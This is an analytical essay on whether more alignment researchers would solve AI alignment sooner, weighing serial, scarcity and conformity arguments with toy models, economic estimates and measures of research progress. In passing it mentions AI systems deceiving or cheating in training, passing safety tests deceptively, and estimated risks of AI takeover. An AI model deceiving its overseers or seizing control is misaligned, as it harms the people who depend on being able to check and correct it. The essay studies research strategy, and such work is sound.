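# Testing whether alignment research speeds up with more researchers

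## The claim that more researchers would not solve alignment sooner

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and avoid harmful aims. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for deception or cheating in its behaviour, and adjust the training to remove them. Others work on theoretical questions, such as how a system could rewrite itself many times and still keep its original goals. People in the field disagree about how much remains to be done. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But in an early 2026 Transformer article, *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", since models were not yet really superhuman.

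Some researchers hold the headcount claim, which is that adding researchers does little to get alignment solved sooner. The claim is only about timing, so someone can hold it and still think that a larger field would catch more faults in existing models or be more likely to succeed eventually.

### Soares on stacking

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, wrote in 2023 that alignment researchers did not seem to him to "stack". Researchers stack if a highly skilled team four times the size finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares saw the people who lead research each going a separate way. In his view, there was no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who worked on learning from human feedback. John Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either of them, nor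 did the arrival of Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy after him.

Soares accepted that a leader occasionally finds a collaborator who sees things the same way, and that support staff can do some of a leader's work. He thought these together might double one leader's pace. But he had also tried several ways to save significant time by getting people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and all had failed.

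Soares's explanation is that the space of possible approaches is very large and few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through any part of it. A newcomer with such an intuition will therefore probably try a new approach. If every approach takes decades, the date of a solution depends mostly on when the earliest leaders started. He conceded that approaches actually differ in how long they take, so each new leader brings the expected date forward at least a little.

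This is testimony from one well-placed organiser, who did not describe the failed attempts. Readers offered other explanations for the failures. One thought that people trained in mathematics normally fail when they try to manage large projects, and that Soares should have expected many more failed attempts before a success. Another blamed the habits of the online forums where much of the early work appeared. Academics have to build on one another's work because journals reject papers that reinvent known ideas, whereas the forums rewarded people for devising their own versions. If that is right, researchers could learn to stack under different incentives, and the failures have little to do with the alignment problem itself. Another reply was that leaders help one another in a way Soares left out. Each explores part of the problem, and a newcomer who reads the results can rule out in weeks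 ideas that once took years to rule out.

Soares had given a second argument in 2022, aimed at researchers who defended work that made AI more capable by saying that it advanced alignment even more. He distinguished serial research, whose steps must follow one another and so take a minimum amount of time however many people join, from parallel research, which many people can do at once. His clearest example of parallel work was studying an existing artificial mind, since many observers could each examine a part if they had good enough tools for looking inside it. His example of serial work was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. In the worst case, this requires a new generation that grows up with a half-finished theory, sees what is still confused in it, and is young enough to replace it. He thought the history of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum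 physics fit this pattern. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that more people can share alignment work the closer it stays to observing how present systems behave.

One reader objected that the examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. A defender of the argument answered that alignment had not yet reached the engineering stage, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody had invented the framework, the defender said, an enormous number of engineers could work on it in parallel. On this view, the headcount claim applies only until the framework is invented, and an experimenter at an AI company and a theorist at MIRI are likely to disagree about whether it is still missing.

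It is uncertain which work is serial and which is parallel. One reader pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, has a serial part even though it looks like parallel observation, because researchers first had to find a workable way to interpret the current type of network and later findings built on it. Another noted that researchers may learn which serial questions to ask by doing parallel work, in which case extra people would indirectly speed up the serial work.

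### Three claims that people run together

Soares makes two separate claims, and critics of rapid growth have added a third. The three differ in the reason for expecting little from new recruits and in the remedy proposed.

The serial claim is that the steps of alignment research have to be done in order. Yudkowsky (2013) made an early version of this claim in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for "friendly AI", AI with goals that are good for people.) Yudkowsky thought safe AI would need insights that build on one another, while developers could build unsafe AI by combining many pieces made in parallel and relying more on computing power. Faster economic growth would then favour unsafe AI. On this view, even a thousand researchers as able as the best one would have to wait for each step to be finished before starting the next.

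In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but came to the opposite conclusion. Without much population growth, a richer economy means each person gets more work done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among themselves. By the same reasoning, better tools for each researcher can speed up steps that must be done in order, even where adding researchers cannot.

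The scarcity claim is that only rare individuals can do the decisive work. Soares compared research leaders with Napoleon, who never found other generals with the same spark, and with Steve Jobs, who never found a worthy successor. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described the same shortage at OpenAI, which then had about seven people on its scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 staff. OpenAI would have liked to hire more, but few great researchers were working on the problem. Scarcity alone does not imply that more researchers would be useless, because if the right people exist and are merely hard to find, searching for them and finding another ten might help a great deal. One reader of Soares's argument complained that the field simply waited for geniuses to turn up instead of searching for them. Another writer, discussing funding, drew a comparison with the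 way professional basketball teams search for talent by checking up on anybody over seven feet tall.

The conformity claim is that a larger field explores less. In 2022, a commenter on an essay by Kat Woods and Amber Dawn that called for far more alignment researchers argued that large groups need rules and shared standards to function, that newcomers need mentors, and that the standards and the mentoring both push people towards whatever the group already believes. Leading researchers had told the commenter that their surroundings had become worse for thinking as less experienced people arrived. The commenter also cited the Covid-19 pandemic, when more countries and more scientists could have tried something new than in any earlier pandemic, yet policies varied less from place to place. The serial and scarcity claims imply that additional people achieve little, whereas the conformity claim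 implies that they could do harm by making the existing researchers less productive.

One participant in that discussion disputed the critic's facts and saw a "Cambrian explosion" of new research groups and agendas. The critic agreed that there were new groups but said that nearly all of their agendas were at least five years old. Another participant suggested that newcomers had picked up a habit of deferring to authority, which the field could change without shrinking.

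The commenter's claim that newcomers conform by crowding into old directions is also in tension with Soares's account of stacking, which complained that able newcomers scatter in new ones. Both could be true if the few leaders scatter while the many followers crowd into existing work. But anyone who cites both as evidence against hiring should say which kind of recruit they mean, because a field that wanted more exploration would welcome the people Soares described.

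### The case that more people would help

Even if researchers' efforts do not stack, adding researchers can still bring the date forward. Several of Soares's readers argued that nobody knows in advance which approach will work or how long it will take, so each additional leader adds a chance that somebody has picked a short path. The benefit depends largely on how much the paths vary in length. More leaders could save decades if some promising approaches take three years and others fifty, but would save almost nothing if every approach needs at least twenty-five years. Soares accepts the principle in his concession about paths of different lengths, so the remaining dispute is over the size of the effect.

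Woods and Dawn argued that the field's progress was about what one would expect from so few people. They estimated that about 150 people worked full time on technical safety in 2022, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. Most scientific breakthroughs, they wrote, come after thousands of scientists have spent decades on failed attempts, and they concluded that alignment probably needs tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. This is a good answer to anyone who takes slow progress so far as proof that the problem is intractable. It is a weaker answer to the claim that more researchers would not solve alignment sooner, because their estimate also calls for decades of work. Someone who thinks the work has to be done in sequence could accept the estimate and still ask how much sooner tens of thousands of researchers would finish than a few hundred.

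Christiano disputed the serial claim in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2013 essay. He broke the case for slower economic growth into five propositions, one of which was that the main extra difficulty of safe AI, compared with unsafe AI, is the serial depth of the problem. He saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of the five, and gave all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event can be made to look improbable by listing enough preconditions for it. He put the odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 in favour of safe AI containing insight-heavy problems that are hard to divide among researchers. Neither of them had data. Their dispute was also about whether safety is more serial than the rest of AI research, so Christiano could be right that it isn't and additional people might still do little to speed up either.

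Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, rejects the scarcity claim's premise that alignment depends on a decisive insight. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argued that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, just as none solved computer security. Barak expects safety to require several layers of defence, each covering gaps in the others, and much work on data, evaluation and monitoring before and after companies release their models. Many people of ordinary talent can share this work, but Barak's examples show that it can still take a long time. Cryptographers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Airlines took fifty years to cut deaths per passenger kilometre roughly a hundredfold. More engineers might not have sped up these changes much, partly because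 institutions needed time to learn from failures and replace old equipment. Barak's follow-up, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), reported that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. That is some evidence against the need for a new theory, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from additional researchers and how much from better models.

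Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, has argued most directly that effort matters. Transformer quoted him as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI systems taking over in several futures. The estimate was 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for extensive safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These estimates suggest that effort matters greatly, but they do not isolate the effect of the number of researchers, because the futures with the most effort also have the most time.

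Someone who expects more research effort to help greatly may also expect much less from paying to recruit more researchers. In an online exchange about handing alignment research over to AI systems, one participant guessed that huge amounts of well-executed, unglamorous machine-learning research at the right moment could cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. The other asked why, in that case, funders should not offer a billion dollars to every capable machine-learning researcher at once. The first replied that such work is hard to check and scale up, and that getting the machine-learning community to do it well would probably be harder than getting AI systems to do it well.

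### What depends on the answer

The headcount claim affects nearly every decision in running a grant programme. In the early 2020s, grantmakers had money left over after funding everyone they found promising, and looked for ways to use the surplus to produce new researchers. By mid-2023, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, they had more promising applicants than money. If researchers' contributions add up, a lack of money was by then delaying a solution. If the scarcity claim is right, funders should spend on finding and supporting a few exceptional people. If the conformity claim is right, they might do better to fund small groups that have little contact with one another.

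If more researchers would not solve alignment sooner, that is a reason to seek more calendar time rather than more recruits. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, which the current course does not allow. Such a delay has serious drawbacks, which are easier to justify if hiring cannot achieve the same thing. Many people would both hire and delay. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay, guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and proposes more than doubling the field's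 growth rate while gaining time where possible. Nobody knows how much of either would be enough. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* leaves open that the difficulty is on the scale of the Apollo programme, or even close to that of the P versus NP question in theoretical computer science, and those two problems call for very different numbers of people.

Soares has since come to doubt that time and helpers would be enough, even together. In comments on the AI Futures proposal, collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expected people working with AI systems on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He preferred a complete halt. This is another reason to define what counts as progress, since a field could grow and speed up but still agree on a wrong answer.

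Almost all of this argument has relied on analogy and personal experience. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post, one reader asked whether anyone had tried to estimate what share of the research hours alignment needs is serial. Another suggested that historians or freelance researchers list important discoveries, study how people made them, and check whether the division into serial and parallel work fits, but was unsure how to choose the discoveries. Another exchange in the same discussion showed why that choice matters. When someone gave examples of brilliant people succeeding together on a hard problem, someone replied with a list of large projects that had failed after years of effort, including two nuclear propulsion programmes and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

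## What the claim predicts in numbers

According to the headcount claim, adding researchers beyond the field's present size barely shortens the calendar time until somebody solves alignment, so a plot of time against number of researchers is almost flat from that point on. If researchers' contributions add up instead, doubling the number of researchers halves the time. Simple models of research produce both curves and several in between. Some of these models give similar times at one field size and very different times at another, so anyone planning a test has to know which part of the curve it covers.

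### A project with a serial floor

Soares attached a toy model to his 2022 argument about serial research. In the model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are split into 180 chunks that each take one person five years, and the other 100 are split into four chunks that each take one person 25 years. Different people can work on different chunks at the same time, but a second person cannot speed up a chunk by joining in.

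Ten people need 100 years to finish all this work, and twenty need 50. With forty, four people take the long chunks while the other 36 each do five short ones, and everyone finishes after 25 years. A forty-first person could take over a few short chunks, but the long ones would still take 25 years, even with four thousand people. Those 25 years are the serial floor, the least calendar time in which any number of researchers can finish the project.

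In the same model, therefore, research speeds up in proportion to headcount up to forty people and not at all beyond that. Even an accurate measurement can mislead if it covers only part of this range. Someone who compared a field of ten with a field of twenty would find that doubling the headcount halves the time, and might recommend hiring thousands, although going from 100 to 200 would have no effect. Someone who measured only that second increase might conclude that hiring had never helped.

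Soares also gave a less tidy version, in which 1,800 people need ten years for the short chunks because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. Each useful year of work therefore takes twenty years of effort. The minimum time is still 25 years, but reaching it requires more than 700 people. Woods and Dawn estimated that the field had about 150 people in 2022, which is well past the point where adding people stops helping in the tidy version, but so far below it in the less tidy version that doubling the field would roughly halve the time. Even someone who is sure that alignment has a serial part therefore has to estimate how much parallel work remains, and how much effort is wasted on it, to predict whether more researchers would help.

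If each long chunk had to wait for the one before, the project would take at least 100 years, and ten people would be enough to finish it in that time. Ten people would also need 100 years for the original project, so researchers could not distinguish the two by studying a ten-person field. Forty people would finish the original in 25 years but would still need 100 for the sequential version.

Soares was mainly interested in deadlines. In his model, researchers have one year to spare if dangerous AI is 26 years away. Work that brings dangerous AI two years closer leaves them a year short, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

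Computer scientists have standard terms for this, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies to machine learning. A computation's *work* is its total number of steps, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. A computation takes at least as long as its depth, however many processors share it. Soares's project has 1,000 person-years of work and a depth of 25 years.

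*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a related formula, to model people working with AI agents. If a fraction p of a job is parallel, N workers speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/N), which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). If a job takes 1,000 person-years and a tenth of it is serial, ten people need 190 years, forty need about 122, and no number of people can finish in under 100. The time falls gradually toward that floor because the others wait while one person does the serial part, whereas in Soares's model they work on something else. A real field could therefore have a serial floor without a sudden point at which extra people stop helping.

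Both of these curves flatten, but neither turns upwards. Brooks's law, which the software engineer Fred Brooks published in 1975, allows for an upturn. Adding people to a late project increases the burden of communication roughly with the square of the team's size, since ten people form 45 pairs and forty people form 780. If everyone spends 1% of their time on each colleague, a team of 25 does the work of 19 people working undisturbed, a team of 50 does the work of 25 or 26, and a team of 75 does the work of only 19 or 20. In a team of 100, communication takes up 99% of everyone's time. This is one way to quantify the harm that the conformity claim alleges, although the critics of growth worried more about narrowing ideas than about lost hours. Brooks's law also applies to a single project whose members all have to coordinate, and a field can largely escape it by dividing into groups that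 rarely consult one another.

### Independent attempts at the same goal

In the toy model in Soares's 2023 essay on stacking, each leader's separate path succeeds after exactly 30 years, so the first success comes no sooner with two hundred leaders than with two.

One reader found it odd to assume that every path takes the same time and suggested an exponential distribution instead. Under that distribution, an ongoing attempt has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, however long it has been going. If a single attempt takes 30 years on average, the first success among n independent attempts comes after 30/n years on average. Four leaders who never speak to one another would therefore need 7.5 years on average, the same as if they worked together and progressed four times as fast as one.

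*Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) works out the general case for computer searches whose running time varies by chance from run to run. In this setup, n copies of the search run until one finds an answer. The probability that no copy has finished by a given time is the probability that a single copy has not finished, raised to the power n. If every attempt takes a minimum time x₀ plus an exponential wait with mean m, the expected time to the first success is x₀ + m/n. More attempts therefore shorten the wait but not the minimum. If x₀ and m are both 15 years, one attempt takes 30 years on average, and adding attempts can't bring the expected time below 15 years, so the speed-up is at most twofold.

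| Number of independent attempts | Each takes exactly 30 years | Exponential, mean 30 years | 15 years plus an exponential wait of mean 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 18.75 |
| 16 | 30 | 1.9 | 15.9 |

All three models predict the same average duration for a single research programme, so no amount of data on that average could distinguish them. An investigator needs to know how much the durations vary, and especially how short the shortest ones are.

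Truchet and colleagues predicted the speed-up from the running times of single searches, then compared it with real parallel runs. The prediction matched very well up to 100 processor cores and was within about 20% up to 256. Researchers are less independent than copies of a program that start from different random points, because they read the same papers and may share the same mistaken assumption. In that case, sixteen attempts could be worth only three or four independent ones.

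There is little evidence on how long hard intellectual problems take to solve. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) collected 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 of which mathematicians had settled by January 2012. An exponential distribution with an average wait of 100 years fitted the data reasonably well. So did a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with fewer very short waits, and the data were too sparse to choose between them.

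That choice greatly affects the value of extra attempts. For one mathematical community, the two fitted distributions give almost the same median wait, 69 years under the exponential and 67 under the lognormal. But if 100 such communities worked independently, the median wait for the first proof would be about eight months under the exponential and three and a half years under the lognormal. Hisano and Sornette also excluded waits of less than 20 years from the fit, because the list probably omitted many conjectures that were proved quickly. Those missing cases would best show how much extra attempts help. The growing number of mathematicians also made the underlying distribution harder to identify.

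In these models every attempt eventually succeeds. Suppose instead that each attempt takes 30 years and has only a 5% chance of working. Ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success after 30 years, and fifty have a 92% chance. A success still takes 30 years, but the larger field is much less likely to reach year 30 with nothing and have to start again.

Attempts may also differ in quality. A reader simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few draws are vastly larger than the rest, and found that the expected best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derived standard features of economic models by treating ideas as draws from one such distribution, the Pareto. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea is better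 than x falls as 1/xᵃ, and the typical best of n ideas grows as n to the power 1/a. A hundred times as many ideas therefore yield a best idea nearly a hundred times as good when a is close to 1, but less than five times as good when a is 3.

The shape of the tail affects the date less than it affects the quality of the best idea. If alignment needs one idea above a fixed standard, each new idea has the same small chance of meeting it, and ten times as many researchers cut the expected wait to a tenth. The reader who ran the simulation accepted that Soares's point still holds if every idea also needs a minimum time to pay off. The curve then looks like the last column of the table.

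The scarcity claim has to assume that the field has already attracted nearly everyone who could produce the decisive idea, so that such people would be far rarer among new recruits. If only one recruit in a hundred could produce it, a tenfold expansion would still find ten times as many such people, as long as the proportion stayed the same.

### The returns exponent and its published estimates

Economists have long estimated how research output responds to the number of researchers. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones writes the rate at which new ideas appear as νH^λA^φ, where H is the amount of research labour, A is the stock of existing ideas, and ν is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If the returns exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas at that moment. If λ is 0, doubling them has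 no effect. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates in a meta-analysis and found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, where journals favour certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour and in studies that used statistical methods designed to separate cause from effect. The headcount claim is a causal claim about labour, so 0.2 may be too low for it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reviews earlier work and lists values from 0.10 to 0.85.

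The individual estimates are weaker than that range suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, fitted Jones's model to American productivity between 1948 and 2014. Its best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, which was too large to rule out zero. The number of researchers and productivity had both risen steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. This made it nearly impossible to tell whether progress was slow because ideas were getting harder to find or because extra researchers added little, and the 67 years of data were only about as useful as three years for separating those two effects.

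They had better data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every improvement. They estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, and could reject zero. But the input was the number of tests the project's computers completed each day, which is closer to experimental capacity than to headcount. For four other areas of software, they counted the researchers who had published papers, and had only one figure for the speed of progress in each area. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 6. For programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, it was 2.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 11. Both intervals are compatible with either severe crowding or researchers making one another far more productive.

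Even the chess result may not be causal. People join a project when it looks promising, so progress can attract effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence that changed effort without otherwise affecting progress, but found none they trusted. Alignment has the same problem, because a striking result tends to attract new researchers.

Later recruits may also be less able than earlier ones, which would lower average output and could be mistaken for crowding. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while research tripled its share of the workforce. They inferred ability from earnings. For example, people who moved from research to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers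 on the margin were weaker than average.

If headcount triples while average ability halves, effective labour grows by only 50%. Someone who counted heads would then estimate λ at about 0.4, even if adding people of equal ability would raise output proportionally. A funder who will recruit in the same way as before should expect the lower returns implied by that estimate. However, Ekerdt and Wu traced the fall in average ability mainly to the expansion of college education, and an alignment field that drew experienced scientists from other disciplines might avoid much of it.

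### Why more output need not mean an earlier date

The exponent λ describes the rate of output, whereas the headcount claim is about when the work will be finished. Jones's equation can convert one into the other. If solving alignment requires a fixed stock of ideas and the number of researchers, H, stays constant, the time needed is proportional to 1/H^λ. The exponent φ doesn't affect this relationship. If ideas get harder to find, the whole job takes longer, but extra people still shorten it by the same proportion. With λ at 0.2, doubling the field cuts a 30-year job to 26 years, and a tenfold increase cuts it to 19. With λ at 0.39, as in the chess data, the figures are 23 and 12 years. With λ at 1, they are 15 and 3.

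The conversion fails if alignment has a serial floor, meaning a minimum time that more researchers can't shorten, because the equation doesn't include one. For any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could solve alignment in an afternoon. In Soares's toy model, a field of 40 completes 36 short chunks in the first five years, while a field of 184 can put 180 people on the short chunks and complete all 180. With 4.6 times the people, the larger field produces five times the output. An economist would therefore estimate λ at slightly above 1 and conclude that researchers stack, even though both fields finish after 25 years.

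Under Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts with Amdahl's, additional workers can take on more problems in the same time even when they cannot finish a fixed problem sooner. A larger alignment field might test many more models for deception each year, which would be valuable, without bringing a general solution any closer. More workers can also reach a fixed result sooner. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories reached performance milestones sooner than one, but wrote three times as many papers. A test of the headcount claim therefore has to measure the time taken to reach a fixed result, because counts of papers, patents or new methods can be high in a field that will not finish any sooner.

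The floor may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide AI research among many workers as something that technology can improve, at a rate that needs its own estimate. In Soares's model, a way to split each long chunk between two people would lower the floor from 25 years to 12 and a half. A field that had more researchers than it could use last year might then need more.

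### Comparing alignment with other fields

One reader objected to the idea of stacking, arguing that nothing scales linearly. Nobody thinks that a million people could build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than 1,000 people could. The reader said that a manager who quadruples a team has to work very hard to have any hope of halving the time, and that the same is true of designing computer chips or writing web applications. If so, researchers who fail to stack are no different from people in other fields.

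The objection is right that Soares's definition sets a standard that hardly any collective work meets. Halving the time with four times the people corresponds to a λ of 0.5. At the meta-analysis average of 0.2, four times the people still need 76% of the time. If a study found the same value for alignment, researchers would have failed to stack by that definition, but alignment would still be typical of research fields. The objection is little help to a funder who needs a solution within ten years and is deciding whether to hire, because if all research scales badly, so does alignment research.

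The comparison with other fields matters most for the race between alignment and the rest of AI research, the subject of Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano. Suppose that alignment and dangerous AI are both 30 years away, with λ at 0.2 for alignment and 0.4 for AI capabilities research. If both fields double in size, dangerous AI arrives after about 23 years and the alignment solution after about 26, which is too late even though alignment research has sped up. A fair comparison has to measure both fields the same way, such as by the time that teams of similar ability take to reach a target of similar difficulty. An estimate from patents or national productivity therefore can't be the benchmark for one from alignment experiments.

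It also helps to decide in advance how small an effect counts as "little", because Soares already concedes a tiny improvement and finding one would not refute him. "Little" could reasonably mean that doubling the field saves less than a tenth of the remaining time, which corresponds to a λ below about 0.15. That threshold is uncomfortably close to the published average of 0.2, at which doubling saves 13%. A study that finds no significant effect supports the headcount claim only if it was large enough to detect a saving of a tenth.

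Evidence against one version of the claim need not count against the others. For example, evidence that ordinary recruits speed up experiments would weaken the scarcity claim but leave open whether a theoretical step still takes 25 years.

| Version of the claim | Expected effect of a larger field | Result that would count against it | Result that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial: the steps must follow one another | The date moves forward until the field reaches the serial floor, then stops | Larger groups of equal ability reach a fixed result much sooner, on work that defenders of the claim had named in advance as serial | Output rises with headcount because people complete more parallel work |
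| Scarcity: only rare individuals can do the decisive work | The date moves only when one of these individuals joins | Recruits chosen at random from qualified applicants bring hard results forward about as much as the most highly rated ones | Average output falls as the field grows, which crowding could also cause |
| Conformity: a larger field explores less | The date stops moving forward, or moves back | Existing researchers keep up their pace as newcomers arrive, and the number of distinct approaches grows | New groups appear but pursue old agendas under new names |
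| Separate paths: leaders do not stack | The first success comes at nearly the same date however many leaders there are | Independent attempts at comparable problems vary greatly in length, and the quickest take a small fraction of the average time | Leaders work in different directions, which is compatible with a date that falls as 30/n |
| Alignment is harder to divide than other research | Extra people save less time than they would elsewhere | Extra people save as much time on alignment tasks as on other research tasks of similar difficulty | λ for alignment is below 1, as it is in most published estimates for other fields |

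## Which outcomes would measure progress in alignment

The outcome that matters is whether and when AI systems much more capable than people turn out to be aligned. Nobody can observe this in time to test whether more researchers speed up alignment research, because funders have to decide whom to hire long before then. It will also happen only once, so nobody can compare it with a world that had half as many researchers.

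*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as a problem of finding evidence of absence. Researchers have to show that a system will not fail catastrophically, but it would be unethical to let it fail in order to find out. No finite set of tests covers everything a general-purpose system might encounter, and a deceptive system might pass them all. Any study of alignment progress therefore has to measure substitute outcomes that appear sooner than a catastrophic failure would.

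| Substitute outcome | What it captures | How soon it appears | How people can game it | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Activity and attention | Months for papers, years for citations | Split one result into several papers, or relabel other work as safety | Parallel |
| Disruption index | Whether later authors cite a paper without citing its sources | About five years | Leave out references | New directions, rather than steps that build on one another |
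| Benchmark scores | Behaviour on a fixed set of test cases | Days | Train on similar cases, or switch to a more capable model | Parallel |
| Planted flaws found | Ability to detect faults that somebody knows are there | Days to weeks | Learn the organisers' habits, or report a fault every time | Parallel, once the tools exist |
| Blind expert grades | Progress that is hard to count | Weeks | Write to the graders' taste | Either, depending on the graders |
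| Adoption by AI developers | Usefulness in real products | Months to years | Adopt a profitable method and call it safety | Parallel work on present systems |
| Time to solve problems named in advance | Calendar time to a fixed result | Months to decades | Name easy problems, or loosen the definition of a solution | Either, depending on the problems |

### Papers and citations

Papers are the easiest outcome to count, and their number has risen fast. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) studied how far safety research addresses racism. To do this, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Over the whole period, nearly three-quarters of safety papers were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking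 a model to find its weaknesses. Only 14 were mainly about scheming and deception. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents and their goals, is the category closest to Soares's examples of serial work, and it accounted for 37 papers, or less than 2%.

That small share is a poor measure of how much theory researchers are doing, because many theorists publish elsewhere. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues used software to group alignment texts by similarity, without choosing categories in advance. They found five clusters and rapid growth from 2017. Applied work appeared mostly on a preprint server and theory mostly on an online forum, where a few prolific authors wrote much of the work on foundations. A count of conference papers would therefore miss much of the serial work, but including the forum would make the count depend heavily on how often a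 few people post.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. For January 2020 to March 2025, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies about 16% of a sample of generative AI papers from universities and companies as work on safety and reliability. Silva's figure for 2020 to 2025 is 3%, partly because Silva sampled papers from all of AI and partly because Silva left out general work on reliability. Testing the conformity claim requires counting separate approaches, which is even harder. According to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the field has "nearly no ratchet", and researchers have no shared knowledge of which agendas others have abandoned or renamed.

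Citation counts are weak evidence of progress. If a field doubles in size and everyone keeps writing and citing at the same rate, total citations double even if nobody learns anything. Publication also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%.

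### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, is meant to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that extend it. It uses three counts of the papers published in the t years after the one under study:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

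The index is then

CD_t = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 12 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite both it and its references, and 24 cite only the references, the index is 8/40, or 0.2.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index had fallen for decades across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to database entries with no recorded references. For such an entry N_B and N_R are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped nearly a million papers with that score from the published charts, although they remained in the averages. When Holst and colleagues excluded them from the averages,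 the decline for papers almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that their own database listed without references and found that 93 cited earlier work.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, but items such as obituaries, book reviews and children's books by Dr. Seuss. They found 48 of the critics' 100 papers in the original study's database, and the database had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. When they used the critics' preferred data and excluded every entry without references, disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

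*Nature* published both sides on August 12, 2026. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, although the published comment's title uses the weaker wording that artefacts "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the decline remains large. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies and finds their results largely consistent in direction, but three of its five authors also wrote the original paper.

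The reply answers the specific complaint well, and some of the decline is probably real, but the index is still a poor choice for alignment. Forum posts often have no formal reference list, so a database would give many theoretical posts either the maximum score or no score. The formula also penalizes serial research. When each insight builds on the last, later authors tend to cite the whole chain, which raises N_B and pushes the score of every step below zero. A newcomer who ignores existing work and starts a separate line of research can score much higher. A rising index might therefore mean that researchers were failing to build on each other's work.

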